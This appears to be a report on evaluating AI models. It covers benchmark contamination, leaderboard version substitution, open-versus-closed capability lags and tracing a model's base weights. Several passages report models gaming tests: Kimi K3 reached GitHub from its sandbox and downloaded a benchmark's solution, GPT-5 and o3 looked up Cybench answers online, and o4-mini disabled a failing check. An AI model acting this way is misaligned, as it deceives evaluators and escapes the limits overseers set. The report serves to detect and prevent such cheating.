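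Another possibility is that V4 Pro is weaker at unfamiliar work. A developer can train a model on thousands of tasks similar to those in SWE-bench Verified without using any of its questions. The model does get better at repairing popular software libraries, but less of that skill may carry over to translating whole programs. Such a model would score just as well on newly collected faults but still do badly on PortBench. Distillation from a closed model could also produce uneven scores. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has a similar gap, scoring 75% on SWE-bench Verified and 42% on PortBench. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

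The scaffold might also explain some of the gap, since CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent. An evaluator could test this by running V4 Pro on PortBench in DeepSeek's preferred scaffold and Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's, with several budgets. The scaffold is less likely to explain the 17-point gap on ARC-AGI-2, because CAISI lists agent budgets only for the software and hacking tests.

On present evidence, the choice and difficulty of the tests explain most of the disagreement. It is unclear whether V4 Pro is also weak at unfamiliar work, and the published scores can be explained without contamination.

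### The objection to private tests

Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench's tasks or rerun the test. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China over AI and may welcome a finding that Chinese models are well behind. A sceptic could therefore reasonably prefer the public benchmarks DeepSeek reports, which anyone can rerun.

CAISI responds that it committed to its suite beforehand and did not choose benchmarks based on results. If so, it cannot have dropped tests because V4 Pro did well on them. But a suite chosen in advance can still favour American models or include tests with mistakes in them. The suite also changes over time. By July, CAISI's table of results no longer included ARC-AGI-2, and ExploitBench had been added.

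Serious bias is less likely because ARC-AGI-2, which comes from a foundation outside the government, shows about the same gap as PortBench, although CAISI ran ARC-AGI-2 itself. CAISI also published the results in which V4 Pro equalled or beat Opus 4.6, which makes serious bias less likely too.

CAISI's private questions may also be less secret from some developers than from others. The questions leave CAISI's control only when it tests closed models, which it reaches through cloud services. If Anthropic or OpenAI kept them, that company's later models could have an advantage. Nothing in CAISI's results indicates that this has happened, but the risk grows each time CAISI reuses the test.

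CAISI could answer the objection more fully by following its own advice. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that evaluators share data on a representative subset of tasks. Where they cannot share transcripts (the logs of what a model did), it suggests publishing the test settings and how they reviewed the logs. CAISI could also publish a hash of the whole task set before testing and release the tasks once it retires them. Anyone could then confirm that the tasks had not changed and repeat V4 Pro's part of the test with the same weights. Until then, a second institute such as AISI could run PortBench and report whether it gets similar scores.

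### Testing a model for contamination

Evaluators can also look for contamination directly. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut mathematics problems short and asked models to continue them. A model that has never seen a problem in training will rarely reproduce the rest word for word. The table shows how often two small open-weight models reproduced it exactly when given the first 60% of each problem.

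| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5 showed no recall of the last two tests, which are newer than the model. It correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, often without enough information to work out the answer, while Llama correctly answered 2.4%. These results are strong evidence that Qwen's training data included MATH-500. The researchers report similar results for the later Qwen3 models.

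A completion test for memorisation needs new problems for comparison, because the end of a problem can be easy to guess. When given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, which neither model could have memorised, Qwen completed 16.7% of the problems exactly and Llama completed 10%.

The method uses only prompts and outputs, so in principle it works on closed models too. But a service for a chat model usually inserts the prompt into a conversation template, which may make the model answer the fragment instead of continuing it. A tester who has the weights can leave the template out, as Wu and colleagues did.

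They next trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, using a coin toss to decide whether each answer earned a reward. Its MATH-500 score rose noticeably, even though the rewards didn't depend on whether the answers were right. The same training did little for Llama or made it worse. Part of Qwen's gain came from getting used to the chat template, since it had scored much better without the template before training.

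Wu and colleagues trace the rest to a limit in the training method on how far each token's probability can usefully move, in this case to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can drift past either limit, to below 0.4 or above 0.6, and the training then pushes it back. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 to pass the upper limit, which is impossible, so the training never pushes it down. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model is already confident about, which on a memorised problem is the memorised answer.

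To check this, the researchers wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps. On problems of five and ten steps, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. This supports their explanation, but newness was not the only difference between the two tests. The generated problems were long calculations with decimals, unlike those in MATH-500, and the researchers had to use a different reward, which gave partial credit for close answers. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would have been a better control.

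They also compared the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after training. These changed less on MATH-500 than on the new arithmetic, as one would expect if the training had mainly brought out answers the model had already memorised. A tester needs the weights, or unusually generous access, to get all of these probabilities. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studies how this kind of training activates memorised answers inside the network.

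Testing for exact recall reveals copied text, but it can miss training on paraphrased or translated questions. It also does not show how many points contamination added to the score. To measure that, a tester has to compare scores on old and new questions of equal difficulty. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro reports no contamination test, but the weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware could run one on SWE-bench Verified.

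### When the leaderboard tests a different model

A developer has less influence over a public leaderboard than over its own table of results, but it may still choose which version of a model to enter. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, users compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings.

When Meta announced its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it claimed an LMArena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. These showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then tested the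 downloadable version, which ranked 32nd according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta was also able to choose among many candidates, because LMArena let some developers test models privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private models on the leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of its researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

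Keeping only the best score inflates a rating even when the models are identical. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between the two entries. Each rating had a margin of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins, a developer that entered 27 identical copies and kept the best score would gain about 20 points on average from luck alone. Real differences between the candidates would increase the gain. The size of the increase is unclear from the paper's simulation, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

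LMArena also gathered less evidence about open-weight models. Singh and colleagues estimate that 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% of its data up to April 2025, while OpenAI alone received 20.4%. Fewer votes make a rating less certain. Developers can also train on the data they receive. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks.

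Downloadable weights make a substitution like Meta's much easier to expose. LMArena could download Maverick from Hugging Face and rank it alongside the other models. Other researchers could give the downloaded model the published prompts and compare its answers with those that had won votes, using the kind of statistical test that detects altered models on hosting services. With a closed model, outsiders have to trust that the version on the leaderboard is the one customers get. Leaderboards can prevent substitutions of open-weight models by running only published files and listing their hashes. These steps do not reveal how many private candidates the developer tried first, so LMArena would also have to publish the scores of those candidates.

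### Kimi K3 and the answers on GitHub

A model can also find the answers while it is taking the test. CAISI calls this "solution contamination" and distinguishes it from contamination of the training data, because it can happen even when a benchmark is newer than the model.

In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had read a benchmark's reference solution instead of solving the task. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), the company was testing K3's defensive skills in an isolated environment, or sandbox, built with AISI's evaluation software. K3 was able to reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and downloaded the benchmark's files, including the solution, from there. It did not attack any outside system.

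Accounts differ on how much of the internet the model could reach. Business Standard reports that the sandbox stopped incoming connections but let the model send requests out. Paganini (2026) writes in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* that the sandbox blocked most other sites. AISI blamed the tester's configuration, according to Callahan of the news site Forkast, while Frontier Security blamed the model's lack of guardrails.

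Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that K3 lacks guardrails and that this makes it "a very good hacking model". The incident is weak evidence of hacking ability, because downloading a public file takes little skill. It is better evidence of K3's propensity to take shortcuts.

Other models have done this too. In 2025 CAISI searched its old logs and found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark by finding answers online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. CAISI had not told the models that they couldn't look up the answers. According to CyberScoop, an AISI study of Anthropic and OpenAI models found that all of them cheated to some extent in hacking tests. Whether K3's behaviour shows a lack of restraint depends partly on what Frontier's instructions allowed.

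How much a looked-up answer raises a score depends on the number of tasks in the test. Cybench has 40 tasks, so a single looked-up answer can add 2.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found two cases among 498 tasks in which o3 read a newer version of the software that already contained the fix, which added at most 0.4 points.

Testers can block all network access except the connections a task needs. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline. For hacking tests, it lets models install software packages and visit a short list of approved sites. Approved sites can still expose answers, because GitHub, for example, holds benchmark solutions as well as useful tools. Package installation can leak answers too. In some of CAISI's older tests, o3 installed the latest version of a library to see how its developers had fixed the fault. A tester could prevent this by supplying a local store of packages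 that predate the fix.

Isolation can also make a test less realistic. An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights can give it full internet access, so an offline hacking test may underestimate how much the model could help that attacker. Private tasks with no published solution avoid much of this problem, because testers can allow wider internet access without giving away the answers.

Testers also need to read the logs, since an automatic marker may accept a copied answer. Logs also reveal shortcuts that don't need the internet. In one CAISI test, GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but instead it sent random data until the server stopped responding. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks on SWE-bench Verified with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the faults, in one case by disabling the failing check.

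Long agent runs produce too much text for people to read in full. CAISI therefore has several AI models search the logs for cheating first, and gives them the intended solution for comparison. People then check the suspicious cases. CAISI warns that this process can still miss some cheating.

When reviewers find a copied answer, CAISI suggests discarding the attempt or marking it as a failure. Marking it as a failure discourages cheating but may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding it leaves the model's ability on that task unknown. To measure capability, the tester can fix the gap in the sandbox that allowed the copying and run the task again.

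## Turning scores into a lag in months

Defenders and policymakers often want to know how many months open-weight models are behind the closed frontier. AISI treats this lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. To calculate a lag, an evaluator combines test results into one score, decides which models count as the frontier, finds an earlier frontier model that the open-weight model matches, and subtracts the earlier model's release date from the open-weight model's. Evaluators make different choices at each step, and their estimates for the leading open-weight models of 2026 range from about two months to more than eight.

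### Combining tests into one score

CAISI combines its tests with item response theory, a method developed for comparing students by their answers to exam questions. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as a question. Every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, on the same scale. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The model's odds of success are then

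p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ).

If models A and B attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is

e^(θ_A − δ) / e^(θ_B − δ) = e^(θ_A − θ_B).

The difficulty cancels out, so A's odds exceed B's by the same factor on every task. CAISI publishes abilities on an Elo scale, like the one that rates chess players, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. One unit of θ is therefore worth 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. For two models with scores R_A and R_B,

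ratio of odds = 10^((R_A − R_B) / 400).

Only differences between scores mean anything, because adding 100 points to every model and every task would leave all the predictions unchanged.

In CAISI's report of May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference gives an odds ratio of 10^1.15, or about 14. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time, its odds of success are 4. V4 Pro's odds are 4 / 14.1 = 0.28, a success rate of about 22%. Each score has a 95% margin of error of ±28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true odds ratio is probably between 11 and 18, and V4 Pro's success rate on such a task is probably between 18% and 26%.

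CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from a table of which models solved which tasks. In May the table covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The method rates a task as difficult when strong models fail it, and rates a model as able when it solves difficult tasks. It can also place models on one scale when they have not all been given the same tests, which is why CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes results from older benchmarks such as Cybench and Humanity's Last Exam.

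### What one number leaves out

The method assumes that ability has a single dimension, so a more able model should do better on every test, apart from chance. The results for two closed models in CAISI's July table don't fit this assumption. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 6 points higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 17 points lower on PortBench, although both tests measure software engineering. Both gaps are more than 2.5 times their standard error.

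CAISI says it chose this version of the theory because it is simple and predicts results well. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to predict most results fairly well, since a model that is better at one kind of task is usually better at others. It is less reassuring for estimating a lag, because the choice of matching earlier model depends on that single number.

An older assessment shows how much the estimated lag can depend on the test. CAISI (2025) compared Kimi K2 Thinking with other models one benchmark at a time and gave no overall lag. On the mathematics test SMT 2025, Kimi scored 93.1% and GPT-5, released three months earlier, scored 91.8%. On the hacking test Cybench, Kimi scored 40.0%, below the 46.9% scored by Claude Opus 4, which was five and a half months older. These results would put Kimi less than three months behind on SMT 2025 but more than five months behind on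 Cybench.

An overall score has to weigh such results against each other. CAISI gives equal weight to each domain and, within a domain, to each benchmark. Let w_j be the weight of task j, and x_j be 1 if the model solved it and 0 if not. If the weights enter the calculation in the usual way, the best estimate of θ is the value at which

Σ w_j (x_j − p_j) = 0.

CAISI picks the ability at which the model's expected weighted score equals its actual weighted score, so the weights matter a good deal. V4 Pro's average over the nine benchmarks in the May table is about 5 points below Opus 4.6's if all benchmarks count equally, but about 8 points below if all domains count equally. Under equal domain weights, ARC-AGI-2 gets a fifth of the weight because it is the only abstract-reasoning test of the nine, and it accounts for 44% of the 8-point gap. CAISI's calculation also uses individual tasks and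 older benchmarks, so these averages only indicate the direction of the effect.

The right weights depend on what the reader wants to use the model for, so nobody can show that equal weights are correct. A company that needs help with software has little reason to give abstract puzzles as much weight as programming. CAISI could publish the lag under several sets of weights to show readers how much the choice matters.

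Mathematics also gets a fifth of the weight, but a model that is good at it can gain little. Opus 4.6 scored between 92% and 95% on the three mathematics tests, so no rival could lead it by more than 8 points on any of them. It scored 63% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a weak rival could trail it by tens of points. This difference works against V4 Pro, which was ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and well behind on the puzzles. Harder mathematics tests might help or hurt V4 Pro, since its lead on easy problems may not extend to difficult ones.

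A further weakness of V4 Pro's hacking score is that CAISI assumed a single ability twice, first when it used item response theory to estimate the score from a sample of puzzles, and again when it combined that score with the others.

### Finding the matching model

Once every model has a score, the evaluator has to define the frontier. CAISI counts a model as part of a country's frontier if it scores higher than any earlier model from that country. It then fits a straight line through the frontier models released since the launch of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason at length before answering. CAISI measures the lag between American and Chinese models, which equals the lag between closed and open-weight models only while the best American models are closed and the best Chinese models are open.

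Epoch AI (2026) compares open-weight models with all others using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months.

Epoch AI's "not significantly better" standard is generous to open-weight models. Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results, recalculated every score, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

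A rough check favours the longer figure. The average difference in score over the same period was 8 points. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months.

The starting date matters as much as the score. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the ECI. GPT-5, from 7 August 2025, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. Suppose that no other model moved the frontier in between. Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, and there are two ways to count its lag:

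- From GPT-5's release, the lag is 8.4 months. If no other open-weight model got there sooner, this is how long it took for GPT-5's level of ability to become downloadable.
- From Gemini 3 Pro's release, the lag is 5.0 months. This is how long the closed frontier had been ahead of Kimi K2.6.

A defender preparing for the spread of a particular ability needs the longer figure, while someone asking how old the best open-weight models look today needs the shorter one. Both are valid, but if a report gives only "the lag", readers have to guess which figure it is.

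Raschka counts the lag from the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight one. On 3 December 2026, this put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177. Ergo scored only 14 points lower than K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, but its lag was 84 days longer. Closed models improve in steps, so a slightly lower score can match an open-weight model to a much older closed one.

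The lag also grows as time passes, even if the model doesn't change. When Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the matching model, Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days old. By 3 December it was 93 days old. Similarly, GPT-5.2 was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out in June, and seven months old by 17 July, when NIST (2026), CAISI's parent body, published the assessment comparing the two.

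Evaluators also have to decide when an open-weight model counts as released. Counting from 27 October, when K3.1 Pro was available only through Moonshot's API, shortens its lag to 56 days. A defender worried about the loss of safeguards should count from the date the weights were published.

Averages over completed matches can leave out the longest lags. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) examined results from WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. It found that open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4 and had still not caught up with o1 after 11 months. An average over completed matches would have excluded o1, although its lag on WeirdML was already well above the three-month average that Epoch AI reported on the ECI in October 2025. WeirdML's author warned that the data were very limited.

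Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and an ECI score requires enough results on public benchmarks. The leading companies also do not always release their best models, so any lag behind released models understates the lag behind what those companies have.

### AISI's direct comparison

AISI avoids the combined scale by running models on the same hacking tasks and looking for closed models with similar results. Its main comparison uses 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty: 18 for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and 8 for an expert. Each model attempts each task five times, and AISI averages the success rates.

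GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. This held at each level of difficulty, although the hardest level had only eight tasks. AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 20 times as many tokens per task, and GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still matched the same closed models.

AISI matched DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The newsletter Import AI (2026) placed V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on the same chart. If V4-Pro is slightly below Opus 4.5, a strict rule that counts only the models it equalled could give a lag as long as eight and a half months. With 70 tasks, an average near 50% can have a standard error of up to 6 points, so the chart may not be precise enough to show which placement is right.

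AISI also compared the models on simulated networks, where they must carry out a long attack without help. On the 32-step company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on this test is therefore longer than the four to seven months in AISI's headline.

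AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to a real attack than short puzzles are. The longer lag therefore matters more to a defender who mainly fears autonomous attacks, and the shorter one matters more to a defender who fears skilled attackers using a model for separate tasks.

AISI's earlier internal tests found lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The decrease is evidence that open-weight models were catching up in hacking. AISI cautions that the decrease does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

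### Why the same model gets different lags

The table collects the results for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The last row comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which looks for the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

| Measure | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall | Like GPT-5, 8 months | Like GPT-5.2, 6 months |
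| CAISI, hacking | No separate lag stated | Like Opus 4.6, 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Like Opus 4.5, 5 months | Like Opus 4.6, 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Below Sonnet 4.5, over 7 months | Like Opus 4.5, almost 7 months |
| yaroslavvb, general index | Not given | Like GPT-5.4, 3.4 months |

Much of the difference between the eight-month and five-month lags for V4 Pro comes from which model each evaluator matched it to. CAISI chose GPT-5, from August 2025, and AISI chose Opus 4.5, from November. These two models score 150.0 and 149.9 on Epoch AI's index, so V4 Pro could equal both in general ability and its lag would still differ by three and a half months depending on the match. However, AISI compared only hacking ability, and Opus 4.5 may have been better than GPT-5 at that.

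The estimated lag also depends on what the tests cover. CAISI's overall score includes abstract puzzles and software engineering, where V4 Pro did badly against Opus 4.6, while AISI's short tasks include neither. When AISI tested long, autonomous attacks, its result for V4 Pro was much closer to CAISI's.

The two institutes also set different token budgets. AISI thinks its own setup probably slightly understates the open-weight models' best performance. A better scaffold could shorten the lags that both institutes estimated, though it might help the closed models just as much.

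Both institutes place GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking. They used different tasks, so each result supports the other. A six-month lag overall is also compatible with a four-month lag in hacking, because a model can be further behind in some subjects than in others. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.2 at 153.7 and Opus 4.6 at 155.3, and the error ranges overlap heavily.

The fall in the lag from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2 is weak evidence that open-weight models were catching up. In CAISI's July table, the two models' scores differ by at most about 2 points on every test given to both except CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro 32%. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with a closed model four months newer than V4 Pro's match. Part of the apparent progress may come from changes CAISI had made to its tests by July. Comparing both models' scores in the July calculation would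 be fairer.

### Kimi K3 and later models

UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026 but did not give a lag in months. They concluded that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but significantly worse than the best closed models. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not run its own code on the target program in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 of them on average. If the tasks were independent trials, zero successes in 41 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

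On the simulated company network, K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The two most reliable closed models completed the whole attack in six and seven out of ten attempts, while K3 completed it in one.

K3's position on the institutes' combined hacking scale is based only on ExploitBench. Its wider margin of error does not account for the possibility that K3 is better or worse at exploiting browser flaws than at other kinds of hacking.

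A single benchmark can mislead about the gap between two models. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, an odds ratio equivalent to about 19 Elo points. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, they scored 48% and 71%, a gap of about 160 points. ExploitBench alone would have made the two models look nearly level. K3's results on the simulated network do agree with its ExploitBench score in placing it between GLM-5.2 and the leading models. That order is fairly secure, but the distances between the models are much less certain.

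Moonshot has since published K3's weights, as TechInformed reports, so AISI can now run the tests it had planned. A result on the 70 short tasks would be better evidence of K3's lag in hacking than another run of ExploitBench.

K3 looks closer to the frontier on general ability. A Japanese news summary of Raschka's analysis puts K3's lag at 95 days on the day its weights came out. If Moonshot kept to its planned date of 27 July, the matching model came out on 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. K3 may therefore have equalled GPT-5.5 on the Progress Index while still trailing it at writing exploits. The summary also gives release-day lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. These figures show no steady trend, although each describes one model rather than the best open-weight model on every day.

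Later results for hacking are less favourable to open-weight models. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That places it level with the closed frontier of mid-April at the latest, shortly before GPT-5.5 came out, so by this measure open-weight models had not yet repeated the jump that AISI had warned about. The lag had not necessarily grown from AISI's four months, because the two organisations used different tests and rules. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a new visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

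### When a steady lag hides a growing gap

A constant lag in months does not imply a constant gap in ability. Let F(t) be the score of the best closed model at time t, and suppose open-weight models reach each level exactly L months later. The gap in ability is then

G(t) = F(t) − F(t − L),

which is how much the closed frontier improved during the last L months. If the frontier speeds up, G grows even though L stays the same. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. A four-month lag corresponds to a gap of 2 points at the slower rate and 4.7 at the faster one.

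CAISI's scores suggest a larger effect. CAISI found GPT-5 level with V4 Pro, which implies that GPT-5 scored about 800 in August 2025. Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 in April. The leading scores rose by roughly 33 points a month at first and then by about 100. At the earlier pace, a lag of eight and a half months would have corresponded to about 280 points, a factor of 5 in the odds of success. When GPT-5.5 came out, the same lag corresponded to 460 points, a factor of 14. The same lag in months can therefore correspond to very different gaps in ability. However, three models are too few to establish a trend, and a closed model better than Opus 4.6 may already have existed in February.

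If closed and open-weight models both stop improving for three months, the lag grows by three months while the gap in ability stays the same, so it helps to report both the lag and the gap, as Epoch AI does. Between its analyses of October 2025 and May 2026, the average lag rose from three months to four, and the average gap rose from about 7 points to 8.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the best closed models of early 2026 had a horizon of just over three hours on hacking tasks, and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind. The horizon of leading models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so GLM-5's should have been about half as long, or an hour and a half.

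If both trends continued for another year, the closed models' horizon would be about 13.5 hours and the open-weight models' nearly 7. The lag would still be 5.7 months and the ratio two, but the difference between the horizons would have grown from about an hour and a half to nearly seven hours. Closed models could then often complete attacks that take an expert ten hours, while open-weight models usually could not.

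In the same study, researchers reran the tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed, this time with a larger budget of 10 million tokens, and its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. Some of it may come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget. Even so, an attacker who spends more on an open-weight model may get better results than a defender would expect from its measured lag.

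## Finding out which base model a model was built on

Many open-weight models are altered copies of other open-weight models, and their names often don't show it. Evaluators who know a model's base can start with the base's test results and look for weaknesses the copy may have inherited. They can also avoid treating two versions of one model as independent achievements. Developers may omit the base or state it wrongly, so evaluators sometimes have to identify it by examining the model itself.

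### Forks and other kinds of derivation

A fork is a model made by altering another model's weights. Developers can also borrow from a model without using its weights, which leaves different traces.

| What the developer did | Is the result a fork? | Usual trace |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Weights very close to the base's |
| Continued pretraining on a large body of text | Yes | Weights further from the base's, but similar patterns across layers |
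| Merging several models | Yes, of each parent | Weights close to a weighted average of the parents' |
| Quantisation | Yes | The base's weights with rounding errors |
| Reusing a component, such as an image encoder | Only that component | One part matches and the rest does not |
| Copying the design | No | Same layer sizes, unrelated weights |
| Distillation | Not by itself | Similar answers, no trace in the weights |

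An image encoder is the part of a model that turns pictures into numbers the rest of the network can use. A company that trains its own language model and attaches another developer's encoder has forked only the encoder. Whether it can say it built the model itself depends on the rules it agreed to.

A shared design is weak evidence of descent, because developers publish designs that others can copy. OpenLLaMA has the same matrix shapes as Meta's Llama, but its makers trained it independently. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for tracing models, uses OpenLLaMA to check that the tool does not mistake a copied design for a fork. The paper also notes that no comparison of weights can detect distillation. A model distilled from one model may still be a fork of another, if its developer started from the other model's downloaded weights.

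### The model page and the files

The quickest check is the model's page on Hugging Face, where developers can name the base in a field called "base_model". The configuration file, which lists the model's settings, has a name field that may also identify the base. For some models, the base is named in only one of these places, so *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) combined the two. It ignored the free text on model pages, which often mentions unrelated models for comparison.

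Neither field proves which base model was used. Filling them in is optional, and *TensorDex* (2026) notes that users often copy this information from other models or change it so that it no longer shows the true lineage. An evaluator should test whether a named base is correct and infer nothing from a blank field.

The licence may give another clue, for example when a supposedly independent model carries Meta's Llama licence. But a permissive licence is not evidence of an independent origin. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that licences tend to become more permissive as people build on each other's models, sometimes in conflict with the original model's terms.

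The configuration file gives the number of layers and the sizes of the matrices. If these differ from those of the suspected base model, the model is not a simple fine-tuned copy, but a developer could still have built it from that base by adding or removing layers. Another easy check is to compare the tokenizers, which divide text into tokens and number them. Nearly identical vocabularies suggest a connection, but anyone can use a published tokenizer with new weights, and a developer who builds on an existing model can replace its tokenizer.

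### Comparing the weights

If both models' weights are available, an evaluator can compare them directly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each large matrix. The position of each block depends only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so two models of the same shape supply numbers from the same places. If a and b are the two lists of numbers, their cosine similarity is

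cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²).

The result is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, and close to 0 if the lists are unrelated and centred on zero. With about 524,000 independent numbers, the result for unrelated lists typically differs from 0 by only about 1/√524,000, or 0.001. Bin Adil and Aamir got 0.998 when they compared a compressed copy of Mistral 7B with the original, and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool needed to read only 149 megabytes of the copy's 4.4-gigabyte file.

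This comparison fails if the numbers are in a different order. A common file conversion for Llama-type models rearranges the rows of some matrices, and the tool has to undo that before comparing them. Someone hiding a model's origin could rearrange the weights on purpose. The tool therefore makes three further comparisons:

- how widely the weights are spread in each layer, and whether this rises and falls with depth in the same way in both models;
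- the small lists of numbers that the network uses to rescale and shift values between steps;
- the matrices' singular values, which describe how strongly each matrix stretches its input in different directions and do not depend on the order of the rows.

A formula turns the four results into a probability of descent. If one comparison is impossible, the tool uses the average result for unrelated models, so the missing result doesn't count as evidence of a match. The tool reports descent only at a probability of 0.90 or more, and calls anything from 0.50 up to 0.90 inconclusive. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these cautious limits because they think a false accusation is worse than a missed case of descent.

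The tool's developers tested it on 15 models whose publishers had documented their origins, using eight candidate bases. That gave 120 pairs, and in 13 of them the model was built on the base. The tool found all 13 and wrongly matched none of the other 107. The test was small, so even if the pairs were independent, the results would still be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 79% or a false match rate as high as 2.8%. At 2.8%, comparing one model with all 37 bases in the tool's database would produce about one false match on average.

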